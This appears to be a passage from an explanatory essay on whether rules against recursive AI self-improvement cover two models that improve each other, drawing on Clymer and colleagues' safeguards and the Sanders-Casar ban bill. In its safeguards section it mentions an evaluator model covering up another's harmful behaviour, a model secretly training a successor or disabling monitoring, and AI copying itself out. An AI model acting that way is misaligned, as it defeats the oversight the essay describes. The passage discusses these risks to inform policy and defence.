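The June policy restricted Claude's help to other developers, but Anthropic could still use its best model to build the next Claude. Jeremy Howard, another critic whom Willison quotes, proposed the opposite. The company with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for work on frontier AI, while everyone else could have access to it. Howard argued that the frontier would then, by definition, stop advancing. (Howard does not actually want to slow AI down, but thinks that companies which do should start with themselves.)

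Howard's rule would not necessarily stop the frontier from advancing. Suppose one company has the best model, A, and a rival uses A to build a better one, B. The rival may not use B for frontier work because it now has the top model, but the first company may use B to improve A. The two models can then keep improving each other, as in the paired design, without either company using its best model to improve that same model.

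### Which rules would cover the pair?

Many rules about self-improving AI do not mention pairs of systems, so a few words can determine whether they apply. In 2024, an international group of scientists called for a red line on AI systems that improve without human involvement. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes this red line in two ways. In the summary, an AI may improve neither itself nor any other AI unless people explicitly approve and help, but later in the paper the red line covers only a system that improves itself. The first wording would forbid A to change B unless a person approved and helped, while the second would let A and B change each other any number of times.

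Google DeepMind's 2025 safety policy, quoted by Clymer and colleagues, instead addresses the misuse of models that can speed up AI progress, which could lead to unsafe access to "other powerful AI models". That seems to include an A that improves B. But "misuse" is a poor description if A and B do exactly what their operators built them to do.

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a US bill with broader wording, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it. It lists six traits that could lead to superintelligence, and would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of them. The first is the "capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI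 research and development. This would cover A and B if they were competent at improving each other, because it applies regardless of which system's code the research improves.

Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes another of the traits as a system's ability to modify its own functions. The paired design removes only A's permission to edit itself. A probably still has the ability, since a system that can rewrite B could probably rewrite itself if someone let it.

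| Wording | A changes itself | A changes B | A builds a new AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red line, shorter version | covered | not covered | not covered |
| Red line, longer version | covered | covered | unclear |
| Capacity to modify its own functions | covered | probably covered | probably covered |
| Capacity to automate AI research | covered | covered | covered |

The last two rows concern what A is able to do, so they could apply even if A never did it.

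According to a summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill's definition of superintelligence includes systems that someone could easily modify to match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. A fairly weak A might therefore count as superintelligent if B could quickly upgrade it to that level.

Such broad wording also covers much else. Reason argues that the bill would outlaw AI that leading companies already use, because the sponsors' own press release said that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Reason also cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models had recently been improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because of AI's help with research. People could argue about whether that is a "great" acceleration, but the bill also covers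 systems that merely automate the research.

Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that violating the bill could bring up to 20 years in prison. According to Reason, the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. The think tank ITIF (2026) called a ban "a profound mistake" that would give up faster medical and scientific progress. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, was more sympathetic. He thought a temporary pause, perhaps lasting years, might be necessary, but opposed a permanent ban by one country. Some employees of leading AI companies support the bill, but Cappelletti gives it little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress.

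In November, Casar called for a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, which might attract Republican support. When an interviewer asked how it would work, he pointed back to the original bill. A narrower law would need its own definition of recursive self-improvement, and a definition limited to systems that improve themselves would not cover the paired design.

### Safeguards that leave the loop in place

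Clymer and colleagues do not propose to stop AI systems from improving each other. They recommend four safeguards for companies whose AI agents do much of the research:

- Developers should thoroughly understand how their systems are trained and tested, and why they consider them safe, even after AI agents have taken over much of the work.
- They should be able to detect agents that seriously misuse computing power, for instance by starting an unauthorized training run.
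- They should quickly tell their government about any potentially catastrophic risk that comes from AI-accelerated research.
- They should make their systems secure enough that neither outsiders nor employees can steal the software, and the AI systems cannot copy themselves out.

For the paired design, the first safeguard would require people to understand what A and B were doing to each other. Clymer and colleagues also advise against relying on AI systems to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust them. They warn that a model evaluating another might fail to report the other's harmful behaviour, so B's approval would not be enough to show that a new version of A was safe. The second safeguard could reveal a successor that A was training in secret, as long as A could not disable the monitoring.

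The first two should be in place by the time AI agents automate most of a company's research and engineering. Clymer and colleagues say a company has reached this point when giving up the agents would reduce productivity more than laying off half of its engineers and researchers. If output is proportional to staff, that happens once AI more than doubles what each person produces. Anthropic may already have passed this point, judging by its staff's estimates.

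The other two should be in place before AI agents can rapidly improve "their own capabilities or those of other AI systems" to a catastrophic level, with limited computing power and very little human help. This wording covers two systems that improve only each other. Clymer and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare, so a company that started then would not be ready before spring 2027.
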